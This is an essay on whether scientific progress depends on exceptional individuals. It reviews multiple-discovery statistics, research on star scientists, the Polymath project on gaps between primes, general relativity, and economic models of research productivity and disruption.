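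*P*(*n*) = *μ*^*n* × e^(−*μ*) / *n*!

where *μ* is the average number of potential discoverers per idea. With *μ* = 1, scientists miss 37% of the ideas, one person finds another 37%, and two or more people find the remaining 26%. Out of 1,000 ideas that makes 264 multiples, which happens to be exactly the length of Merton's list.

| Independent discoverers | Expected per 1,000 ideas | Merton's list |
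|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

Even if the model is right, the close match doesn't show that discoveries are inevitable. In the model, scientists miss 37% of the ideas in a given period, and 58% of the ideas they do find have only one discoverer. Without that person, the idea would have waited at least until the next period, when it would again have the same chance of being missed.

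The model assumes that all the ideas are ready to be found, that each is equally attractive, and that scientists choose independently and don't stop when they hear of each other's work. Merton's list casts doubt on the second assumption. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triple to double discoveries should equal *μ*/3, the ratio of quadruple to triple *μ*/4, and so on, so each ratio gives an estimate of the same *μ*. In Merton's data the estimates rise from 0.85 to 1.3 to 1.8. One would expect this if some ideas attract far more people than others, though historians may also be better at noticing a discovery that six people claimed than one that two people claimed.

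Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same pattern in Merton's list, in a list of 1,434 multiples that the psychologist Dean Simonton compiled, and in data on protein structures. They also looked at 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an older one, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper and stopped citing the paper it had relied on most. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as a multiple discovery. These multiples too had a long tail of ideas with many discoverers, which contradicts the Poisson model.

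They nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, which doesn't follow. Their data contain only breakthroughs that happened, and two papers that displace the same predecessor may not have been independent. For example, they say Franklin and Gosling proposed the structure of DNA independently of Watson and Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data before they built their model. The method can also miss real simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that if one co-discoverer's paper cites the other's, the usual index treats it as a follow-up and hides the breakthrough.

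Scientists can miss a much larger share of ideas when some ideas attract more potential discoverers than others. Suppose there is still one potential discoverer per idea on average, but a tenth of the ideas attract an average of 8.2 each and the rest attract 0.2. Scientists then find practically all of the popular ideas, nearly always more than once, but miss 82% of the others and 74% of ideas overall. Someone who listed the famous multiples from this world would see a lot of duplication and might well conclude that science misses very little.

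### How often two teams find the same thing

Multiple discovery is much rarer in studies that try to count all the work in a field. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews several of them. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were currently working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, someone else gets the result first in about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, scientists deposit each protein structure in a shared database before publication, so researchers can see when two teams were working on closely related proteins at the same time. This happened with 2.9% of proteins. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the number of patents granted on applications from that period.

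If all ideas were equally attractive, a 2.9% rate of multiples among discoveries would imply an average of 0.06 potential discoverers per idea, and scientists would miss 94% of what they could find. Clancy makes a similar calculation over time. If someone abandons an idea and there is a 2% to 3% chance each year that another person will publish it, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will within twenty years.

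Those figures are for ideas picked at random, but more important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the structural biology data received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins solved by more than one team also earned more citations over the next five years, 26 compared with 17 for the others. If an important idea has a 10% chance of discovery each year, the chance that it is still undiscovered after twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the central discoveries of science are fairly secure against the loss of a few individuals, but many of the more minor ones are not. The ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only after they are found, because few people are looking for them.

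Scientific communities that don't share a literature can end up working on different things. During the First World War, citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the topics of the two sides' papers became steadily less similar. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation from each other for much longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might help. When the Soviet Union opened up, he learned that mathematicians there had done a great deal of work on such problems. American mathematics was at least as large and well funded, but that did not guarantee it would find the same things.

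Sometimes the necessary knowledge exists but nobody combines it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom listed four conditions a person would have had to meet to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, including familiarity with a specialised branch of number theory and a willingness to bet that Erdős was wrong. For some eighty years nobody met all four, and then an AI system found the disproof.

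### Unequal output

The main evidence for dependence on a few people is that scientists differ enormously in output. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of several thousand chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with *n* papers is roughly 1/*n*² of the number with one paper. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, Lotka's law implies that 61% of authors write only one, while the 6% who write ten or more produce 45% of all papers.

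Scientists don't need fundamentally different minds for their output to differ this much. The physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957 that publishing a paper depends on several abilities, such as choosing a problem, recognising a result and writing it up, and that these multiply rather than add. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of eight such abilities would produce about 25 times as many papers. Early success also brings grants, students and equipment, which lead to more papers. And Lotka's law describes the number of papers scientists publish, not how important those papers are.

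In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), Jonathan and Stephen Cole tried to find out whether the less productive scientists matter. The hypothesis is named after the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who thought that science advances largely through the work of mediocre people. The Coles found that physicists at every level, including those who were rarely cited themselves, mostly cited the work of a small elite. They suggested that the number of scientists could perhaps fall without slowing the advance of science.

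Lutz Bornmann and colleagues (2010) repeated the test with papers published in 2003 across the life, health, physical and social sciences. Highly cited papers relied more on earlier highly cited papers than less cited papers did, which supports the Coles. But both studies measure influence by citations, and Michael and Barbara MacRoberts found in the 1980s that a sample of genetics papers cited only about 30% of the work that had visibly influenced them. Authors tend not to cite routine methods and small corrections, the kind of work one would expect from minor scientists. Ordinary researchers also train students and repeat experiments, which earns few citations. A funding agency that wanted to stop funding the unproductive majority would have to identify them before they had done their work.

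### When star scientists die or lose their posts

One can measure how much scientists depend on a star by comparing their work before and after the star disappears for unrelated reasons. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly with similar co-authors of stars who had lived. After a star's death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's saw a larger drop, while working in the same place made little difference. This suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt them more than losing daily company or access to a laboratory.

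A lasting fall of 5% to 8% in co-authors' output is substantial for one death, because a star may have dozens of co-authors, but they still kept more than 90% of their output. The study didn't cover people who had never worked with the star. Azoulay's later research found that these outsiders moved into the subfield and more than made up for the lost papers.

The economist Fabian Waldinger used a much larger shock. In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome professors, and within about a year German universities had lost between 13% and 18% of their physicists, chemists and mathematicians. Some departments lost nobody and others lost more than half their staff, so Waldinger could compare them. His three main studies give answers that seem at first to conflict:

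- Professors who stayed published as much as before, even if their department had lost excellent colleagues (Waldinger 2012).
- Doctoral students in mathematics suffered badly. A difference of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors changed a student's chance of later becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points (Waldinger 2010).
- Departments that lost 10% of their scientists produced less in the short run, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and were still behind in 1980. Losing 10% of their buildings to Allied bombing cost them only a quarter as much, and the effect did not last (Waldinger 2016).

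The results are compatible because a department can decline even if its remaining professors work as well as before. It loses what the dismissed people would have written, trains weaker students, and finds it harder to recruit. Waldinger found that losing stars did particular damage because stars attract other good scientists.

This evidence doesn't measure how much world science lost, because many of the dismissed scientists went on working abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger (2014) found that American patenting rose by 31% in the fields of chemistry in which German Jewish émigrés worked, so the United States gained part of what Germany lost.

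Studies of deaths and dismissals measure how much ordinary productivity depends on star scientists. They can't measure the loss of ideas that only one person would have had, because ideas that never appeared aren't in the data. Assessing that loss requires a close look at individual discoveries, and the best-documented recent example involves a problem about prime numbers.

### Gaps between primes

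The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 17 and 19. Until 2013 nobody had proved the same for pairs within any fixed distance, however large. That May, Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved it for a distance of 70 million.

His method uses patterns of *k* numbers, such as *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 6. A pattern is admissible if no prime is certain to divide at least one of its numbers. For example, *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 4 is not admissible, since one of the three is always a multiple of 3. If *k* is large enough, one can prove that any admissible pattern of *k* numbers contains at least two primes for infinitely many values of *n*. Those primes are no further apart than the width of the pattern, so a proof that works for a smaller *k* gives a smaller gap.

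| | Numbers in the pattern | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, May 2013 | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| Polymath, summer 2013 | 632 | 4,680 |
| Maynard, autumn 2013 | 105 | 600 |
| Polymath, spring 2014 | 50 | 246 |

Much of the field had been heading towards Zhang's result, although it looked like the work of a rare individual. Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had shown in 2005 that bounded gaps would follow from slightly better knowledge of how evenly primes are spread among numbers with different remainders. Specialists knew what was missing but had failed to find it. One of Zhang's key steps was a smoothed version of the three men's method. Pintz (2014), in *On the ratio of consecutive gaps between primes*, notes that Zhang found this step in July 2012, more than six years after a paper about it had appeared online. Zhang had rediscovered this step, but he alone proved the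 missing result about how primes are spread.

Other mathematicians began improving Zhang's number within a week. Replacing one crude estimate lowered it to about 63.4 million, and two more small changes brought it below 59.5 million. A group of these researchers then turned the effort into a Polymath project. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had started these projects in 2009 to see whether many people could do research together in public. Participants post partial ideas as comments on a blog and record what they have established on a wiki. When a discussion gets long, the host summarises it in a new post. Anyone can join or leave, and the group publishes under the name D.H.J. Polymath.

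*The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) collects the participants' own accounts. The work split into five parts, which the project's leader, Terence Tao, likened to a production line. Three teams worked on Zhang's estimates and on combining them. A fourth turned each improvement into a smaller *k*, and the fifth looked for the narrowest admissible pattern of that size. For several weeks the record bound fell almost daily. After about three months the group reached 4,680, roughly 15,000 times smaller than Zhang's bound. The first version of their paper was 163 pages long, and no participant had needed to keep all of it in mind during the research.

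While they were checking the paper, James Maynard, who had recently finished his doctorate, announced a bound of 600. He had deliberately stayed away from the project's work so as not to compete with it. He then returned to ideas from several months earlier about modifying the Goldston–Pintz–Yıldırım method, and saw how to overcome the obstacles that had stopped him. The new method didn't need Zhang's difficult result about how primes are spread. Tao was independently arriving at the same method, though without Maynard's exact figures. Green (2014), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, calls theirs a much simpler proof of Zhang's theorem.

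Maynard then joined the group, and it began to improve his method instead. Faster code and larger computers lowered the bound from 600 to 300, and further work lowered it to 246. *Variants of the Selberg sieve, and bounded intervals containing many primes* (2014) also showed that the bound would fall to 6 if a well-known conjecture about the spread of primes were true. The participants first reached a conditional bound of 8 by raising one quantity above 2. That quantity rose slowly from 1.845 to 1.937 to 1.951, until after several weeks they found a new trick that raised it to 2.018. They then raised a second quantity above 2, which lowered the conditional bound to 6. So the group produced some ideas of its own as well as many refinements.

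The case supports both views, since two people working alone made the largest conceptual advances and the group contributed most of the numerical improvement. Zhang was less indispensable than he seemed in May, because by autumn Maynard had proved the same theorem by a different method. It isn't clear how soon that would have happened without Zhang. Maynard was already studying closely related problems before Zhang's announcement, but he read Zhang's paper and the group's posts before he succeeded, and Tao probably would not have been working on the problem without Zhang's result. The proof might have come a few years later, probably from another exceptional mathematician.

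### What Polymath's record shows

The prime-gap project suited a crowd unusually well. Andrew Sutherland, a participant, mentions that the problem was famous, that it split into nearly independent parts, that one number measured progress, and that Tao could see how everything fitted together. Tao's role makes the project a less pure example of collective intelligence than it looks. Emmanuel Kowalski, another participant, thought that without such strong leadership a paper of that length could have had serious errors, because no author would have mastered every part. The project had perhaps one or two dozen active members, and Kowalski felt that it resembled an ordinary collaboration that anyone could join.

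Other projects had mixed results. The first found a new proof of an important theorem in combinatorics within six weeks. The fourth tried to speed up the search for large primes but got only a modest partial result, and several others began well and then stalled as people lost interest. The fifth took up a question about sequences that Paul Erdős had asked in the 1930s. It stalled in the early 2010s, and in 2015 Tao solved the problem alone, using a reduction the group had found and a new theorem by two other mathematicians. In 2018 the biologist Aubrey de Grey, an amateur mathematician, proved that at least five colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. His proof used a network of 1,581 points, and participants in a later Polymath project helped to shrink it to 509.

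In these cases an individual usually supplied the new approach and the group was good at improving it, though individuals also later used material from groups that had stalled. There are few cases, and the way scientists assign credit may explain part of the pattern. Maynard and Pace Nielsen, who both lacked permanent posts at the time, worried that hiring committees would give them little credit for work published under a shared pseudonym. Someone with a very good idea has a strong reason to publish it alone instead of sharing it in the comments, so these cases probably understate what groups could do if the rewards were different.

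The prime-gap record of 246 stood for twelve years. In August 2026, Stadlmann's *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026) lowered it to 240, the smallest improvement possible, because the narrowest admissible patterns of 50 and 49 numbers have widths of 246 and 240. Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026) reports that she had worked on it for about two years and published quickly because of rumours that OpenAI was working on something similar. Weijie Su, a statistician at OpenAI, had in fact chosen the problem to test an internal version of the company's GPT-6 Astra model. He told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that he had reached 240 on 15 August and later 186. In early September the companies Axiom Math and Anthropic announced 212 and 188.

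Stadlmann and Su apparently reached 240 independently within weeks of each other, after nobody had improved the record for twelve years. Merton would have said the discovery was due. But the second discoverer used a tool that hadn't existed a year earlier, and Axiom built directly on Stadlmann's ideas, so counting every team as independent would overstate the evidence for that view. Su didn't consider 186 a major breakthrough. He thought Zhang's work far more important because it had changed what mathematicians believed they could prove.

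### Why general relativity is the standard example

Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, is the usual example of an idea that needed a rare mind. His special theory of 1905 is a poor example, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of its mathematics. Einstein worked on general relativity from 1907 to 1915, when few other physicists were looking for a new theory of gravity. Newton's theory worked extremely well, and its main known discrepancy was in the orbit of Mercury, which turns by an extra 43 arcseconds per century, about a hundredth of a degree. In Clancy's terms, an idea that few people are looking for is fragile.

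Einstein seems to have held this view. His collaborator Leopold Infeld recalled suggesting that others would soon have found special relativity without him. Einstein agreed, but doubted that anyone else would have found general relativity by then, more than two decades after he had published it.

The strongest evidence that general relativity did not depend on Einstein seems to be that David Hilbert submitted a paper on the same equations five days before Einstein submitted the final version in November 1915. But Einstein had lectured on his unfinished theory in Hilbert's department that summer, and the surviving printer's proofs suggest that Hilbert added the crucial equations later. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström worked more independently and published a rival relativistic theory of gravity in 1912 and 1913, so others had begun to work on the problem. His theory gave the wrong result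 for Mercury's orbit, however, and predicted that gravity does not bend light. Astronomers would have had reason to reject it after the eclipse of 1919, if they had still thought to look for the bending without Einstein's theory.

Physicists later found another route to general relativity. In 1939 Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli wrote down equations for a type of particle that would carry a gravitational force, and between the 1950s and 1970 several physicists showed that making such equations consistent leads to Einstein's theory. Without Einstein, someone might have discovered the theory this way between about 1940 and 1970. But these physicists already knew which theory they were supposed to reach, and if they hadn't, they might have taken much longer or given up.

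Measurements would eventually have pushed physicists toward general relativity even if nobody had yet proposed it. In 1977 engineers testing technology for GPS put an atomic clock into orbit, and it ran fast by about 38 microseconds a day, close to what special and general relativity together predict. Without general relativity, this would have been an obvious anomaly with practical consequences, and hundreds of physicists would have worked on it. The effect of gravity on clocks is only part of the theory, but it would have given them a strong hint.

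A reasonable guess for the wait is therefore anything from ten years to about seventy, and nobody can narrow it much. AISafety.info's thought experiment with ten thousand average physicists doesn't help, because without Einstein the work would have fallen to Nordström, Hilbert, Pauli and their successors rather than to average physicists. Even a forty-year delay would have left most of physics much as it was. Few physicists used general relativity between the mid-1920s and the 1950s, and it became central to astronomy only in the 1960s, after astronomers discovered quasars and pulsars.

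## Estimating what more scientists would add

If some discoveries have to wait for a rare mind, a larger community should make them sooner because it contains more such minds. It can also try more approaches at once. But ten times as many researchers wouldn't make progress ten times as fast, because some would repeat each other's work and together they would use up the easier discoveries sooner. Economists who study long-run growth have an equation that allows for both effects.

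### The equation for idea production

The equation comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*

- *A* is the level of knowledge or technology. Researchers use a stand-in for it, such as crop yields.
- d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which *A* rises, so the left side is the growth rate of *A*, for example 2% a year.
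- *I* is the research input, usually the number of researchers or the money spent on them.
- *λ* is the parallel exponent. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. If it is lower, they lose something by working side by side.
- *β* shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is above zero, the same researchers achieve a smaller percentage gain as *A* rises.
- *θ* is a constant that sets the scale.

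If the number of researchers rose tenfold overnight, the growth rate would immediately rise by a factor of 10^*λ*, or about 5.6 for *λ* = 0.75 and about 3.2 for *λ* = 0.5.

An exponent of 0.75 is a common assumption, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also adopts, but many estimates are lower. A table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates of what appears to be the same exponent from studies published between 1988 and 2006. They range from 0.10 to 0.85, and most are below 0.5. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times as many researchers would only double the rate of progress. However, several of those studies compare patents with research spending, and errors in the spending data tend to lower such estimates.

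*λ* is hard to estimate because steady growth determines only its ratio to *β*. If *A* and *I* both grow at constant rates, the equation can hold only if *β* times the growth rate of *A* equals *λ* times the growth rate of *I*. Dividing the growth rate of *A* by that of *I* therefore gives the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*, which economists call the returns to research. A *λ* of 0.75 with a *β* of 2.4 fits the same history exactly as well as a *λ* of 0.5 with a *β* of 1.6. Erdil and colleagues add that in practice the data often can't rule out even a *λ* of zero, which would mean that research effort made no difference.

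The immediate gain also fades, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the past growth of research effort at about 4% a year. If that growth continues either way, the equation gives the following results for a tenfold increase at the start:

| Years since the increase | Years of ordinary progress made, *λ* = 0.75 | Years of ordinary progress made, *λ* = 0.5 |
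|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 36 | 27 |
| 50 | 101 | 93 |

In both columns the larger community ends up about 58 years ahead and stays there. A community growing at 4% a year takes that long to become ten times larger, so the eventual lead doesn't depend on *λ* or *β*. By the same arithmetic, Bostrom's MegaEarth, with a million times as many researchers, would end up about 345 years ahead. With a *λ* of 0.75, it would gain about 310 of those years in its first decade. Nobody has evidence that the exponents hold at such a scale. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the growth rate would halve in about 33 years with *λ* at 0.75 and *β* at 2.4.

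Researchers need equipment, so hiring more of them without buying more equipment increases research effort less than proportionally. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calculates the growth of research effort as an average of the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending. If half of a field's spending goes to researchers and the rest of its budget stays fixed, ten times as many researchers produce only about 3.2 times the research effort. With a *λ* of 0.75, progress is then about 2.4 times as fast.

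The form of the equation is also an assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a version in which ideas don't get harder to find and the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from one million to ten million researchers would then raise the growth rate by only 17%, but the increase would be permanent.

### Measuring the decline in research productivity

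In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) apply this kind of reasoning to chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole US economy. They treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. They calculate the effective number by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, then divide growth by that number to get research productivity.

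Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the count per chip grew at a steady 35% a year, but the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold. In farming, their narrowest count of research on corn and soybeans rose about 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields grew no faster than before. In medicine they counted the years of life saved by lower death rates, and found that research productivity on heart disease and various cancers had fallen by factors of 1.2 to 25.3. For the economy as a whole, research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s and growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

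These falls don't show how much additional research would achieve, because a field can need far more researchers every decade and still make large gains from adding them. In chips, research effort grew by nearly 7% a year and transistor counts by 35%, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of transistors. In the whole economy, each doubling of effort came with only about a third of a doubling in productivity.

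The measure for the whole economy is total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, consider it useless as a measure of innovation. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its real income per person had doubled. Economies can become less efficient for reasons unrelated to research, and TFP hardly reflects free services such as Wikipedia.

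Guzey and colleagues also tried to overturn the result for chips. Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors, as Bloom and colleagues do in one version, reduces the 18-fold rise in effort to eightfold. Guzey and colleagues then assumed that half of the remaining work had gone into other uses of semiconductors, that the average researcher had become four times less productive as talent moved to software, and that ageing companies had become half as effective. On those assumptions, chip ideas became twice as easy to find. But these three adjustments are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues don't believe that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant. In a reply, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone thinks that as many researchers of equal quality were working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

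*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracks 45 years of patents from all US companies with employees. It confirms that research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed flat. But the number of patents per research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. It fell only among companies listed on the stock market, which earlier researchers had relied on. When a company increased its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% at the start of the period and by about 4.8% at the end. The link between a company's patents and its growth did not weaken either, but the growth that patents don't explain fell.

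According to *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), companies in American manufacturing got more productivity from their research in 2018 than in 1976, but rivals made each innovation obsolete sooner. A company can gain a great deal from such an innovation while the economy gains little. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes this to markets becoming worse at turning new technology into growth.

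Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas may matter more and may have become scarcer. Companies may also now patent things they would once have kept secret. But their evidence makes it hard to blame the slowdown in growth on a shortage of inventions alone. Patents and productivity are both indirect measures of science. General relativity, for example, was never patented and had no visible economic effect for decades.

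### Longer training and larger fields

Scientists could find it harder to make discoveries even if inventions aren't getting scarcer. One reason may be that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that people respond by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly, so they can do less alone and have to work in teams. In his patent data, inventors' age at their first patent rose by more than half a year per decade, team size rose by about 17% per decade, and inventors became less likely to switch fields.

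Nobel laureates and famous inventors followed the same trend. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) found that they were about six years older when they made their great achievements at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning. The age at which they began producing major work rose by about eight years, and they didn't make up for the delay by being more productive later in life.

The opening of the Soviet Union allowed a sharper test because it suddenly gave Western mathematicians much more to know in some subfields than in others. In 2016 Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis reported that teams then grew about 8% more in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest. This supports Jones's mechanism, though the effect is modest.

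The burden of knowledge probably doesn't account for much of the 41-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues found. Starting eight years later takes about a fifth off a forty-year career. The rest would have to come from narrow specialisation and the effort of coordinating teams, which are much harder to measure. *Against the Burden of Knowledge* compares the economy to a car that slows down even as it burns more fuel. The road may have become steeper, but the engine may also be wasting fuel, as scientific institutions might waste the extra money they receive.

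The sociologists Johan Chu and James Evans proposed in 2021 that the size of a field can itself be an obstacle to progress. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, 11.9% at 50,000 and 16.7% at 100,000. In larger fields, the list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and a new paper was less likely to join it. Chu and Evans think that readers who can't keep up with the new papers fall back on ones that everyone already knows.

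A field may also be large because its established papers are good, in which case citing them doesn't indicate a problem. Chu and Evans can't rule this out from citations. But if they are right, the damage appears as soon as a community grows, so it belongs with *λ*. The burden of knowledge belongs with *β* because it depends on how much people already know. Doubling the number of researchers tomorrow would double the number of papers within a few years, but wouldn't immediately lengthen anyone's doctorate.

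### Measuring whether papers have become less disruptive

A common way to ask whether a paper changed its field's direction is to look at the papers that come after it. Some cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list, which suggests that it has replaced them. Others cite both, which suggests that the paper added to them. The disruption index is

*D* = (*n*i − *n*j) / (*n*i + *n*j + *n*k)

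where *n*i is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, *n*j the number that cite both it and its references, and *n*k the number that cite only its references. It runs from −1 to 1. If 12 later papers cite only the paper, 8 cite both and 30 cite only its references, *D* is 4/50, or 0.08.

In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans used this index to compare small and large teams in more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. As team size rose from one to fifty, the disruption percentile fell by 70 points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Large teams more often developed recent, popular ideas, while small teams drew on older, less known work. The difference persisted among papers by the same scientist.

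An important paper can have a low score. One of the 1995 papers reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted seventy years earlier, scores −0.58, and the work behind it earned a share of a Nobel Prize. If large teams are better at following up what small teams begin, a growing community that shifts entirely to large teams could run short of things to follow up. The data can't show how close science is to that point.

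In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score of papers fell by 92% in the social sciences and by almost 100% in the physical sciences. But the number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed about the same, so the average fell because scientists published more papers that changed little in their fields. Park and colleagues suggested that scientists were drawing on a narrower range of earlier work.

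A year later, Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that most of this decline was an artefact of the data. If a database has no reference list for a paper, no later paper can appear to cite its references, so the paper in the example above would score 20/20, or exactly 1. Missing reference lists are more common for old papers, which raises the average for early years. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents and found that most of the papers with missing lists did have references. They also found that a plotting error had left these papers out of Park and colleagues' charts of the scores, although the averages still included them.

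Park and colleagues replied that a significant decline remains after removing papers without references, and that it appears even in their critics' regression. Other researchers have criticised the index itself. Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out that reference lists have become longer, so more papers cite any given older work. This increases *n*k and pushes scores towards zero whatever scientists are doing. If *n*k in the example rises from 30 to 80, *D* falls from 0.08 to 0.04. Jeffrey Macher and colleagues found that much of the decline for patents comes from missing citations to older patents.

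Part of the 92% to 100% fall therefore comes from the database and part from citation habits, though a smaller decline may be real. Even if it is, the steady number of highly disruptive papers suggests that more researchers have produced more ordinary work and about as much exceptional work as before.

### Chollet's simulation of a single field

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), François Chollet argued that science advances by roughly the same amount each year, although its resources have grown exponentially. He wrote that physics did not improve fiftyfold between 1940 and 1990, and may have progressed less in those years than in the previous fifty. He offered a simple simulation to explain why progress has not kept pace with resources.

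Chollet simulated a new field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random required effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each, and each chooses the remaining discoveries that give the most total impact for that effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially with each successive researcher, and that exponentially growing resources just cancel out this decline.

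Chollet's results don't support an exponential fall, in which each score would be the same fraction of the one before: 310 is 39% of 801, but 246 is 79% of 310. If discoveries are spread evenly over all combinations of impact and effort, the total for the first *n* researchers grows in proportion to the square root of *n*, until about 17 of them have achieved two-thirds of the available impact. If the first researcher adds 801, this predicts that the second will add 332 and the third 255, close to Chollet's 310 and 246.

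How quickly the scores fall makes a great difference when the number of researchers keeps doubling. The table shows the total impact under three patterns that all start at 801:

| Researchers so far | Each scores half as much as the one before | The *n*th scores 1/*n* of the first | The total grows with √*n*, as in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 801 | 801 | 801 |
| 2 | 1,202 | 1,202 | 1,133 |
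| 4 | 1,502 | 1,669 | 1,602 |
| 8 | 1,596 | 2,177 | 2,266 |
| 16 | 1,602 | 2,708 | 3,204 |

If scores fall exponentially, progress stops almost immediately, however many researchers are added. Progress becomes linear only in the middle column, where each doubling of researchers adds nearly the same amount. In the last column, each doubling adds 41% more than the one before, so when resources grow exponentially, progress grows exponentially at half that rate until the discoveries run out. In the standard equation, this corresponds to *λ* = 1 and *β* = 2.

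The early drop from 801 to 310 also depends on the assumption that each researcher knows in advance how important every discovery will be and how much work it will take. If researchers chose at random, each would score roughly 100 points, since the average discovery has an impact of 50 and takes 50 points of effort. Scores would tend not to fall until almost no discoveries were left. Real scientists are somewhere between perfect foresight and random choice, and the sleeping beauties show how poorly they sometimes judge importance.

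The simulation also leaves out the ways one discovery can make another easier or possible. Chollet saw the problem and added paradigm shifts, changes in a field's basic ideas that open up new discoveries. But he assumed that these shifts also come from a finite pool and that their impact falls exponentially, so he got linear progress at the higher level for the same reason as before.

Chollet admitted that he had no data and had chosen evenly spread random numbers for that reason. He later cited as evidence a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who had asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries. The ratings changed little from decade to decade, although the number of scientists and their funding had risen sharply. This fits constant progress better than exponential progress, but the prize recognises only a few discoveries each year, so it can't show whether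 the number of discoveries just below that level has grown. Chollet returned to the claim in a 2017 essay on AI, to which Yudkowsky replied.

### What counts as progress, and when a new field starts

These estimates depend on what counts as one unit of progress, and the choice can reverse the result. Guzey and colleagues show this by measuring research productivity in chips two ways from the same transistor counts. Productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number.

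Bloom and colleagues chose units in which a constant flow of ideas produces constant exponential growth, and acknowledged that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues didn't use this benchmark for medicine, where they counted years of life saved because life expectancy has risen by roughly constant amounts. Guzey and colleagues calculate that, for 1975 to 2006, research productivity in medicine would fall 1.9-fold if measured by percentage growth instead, and rise 1.2-fold if each extra year of life is assumed to take more ideas than the last.

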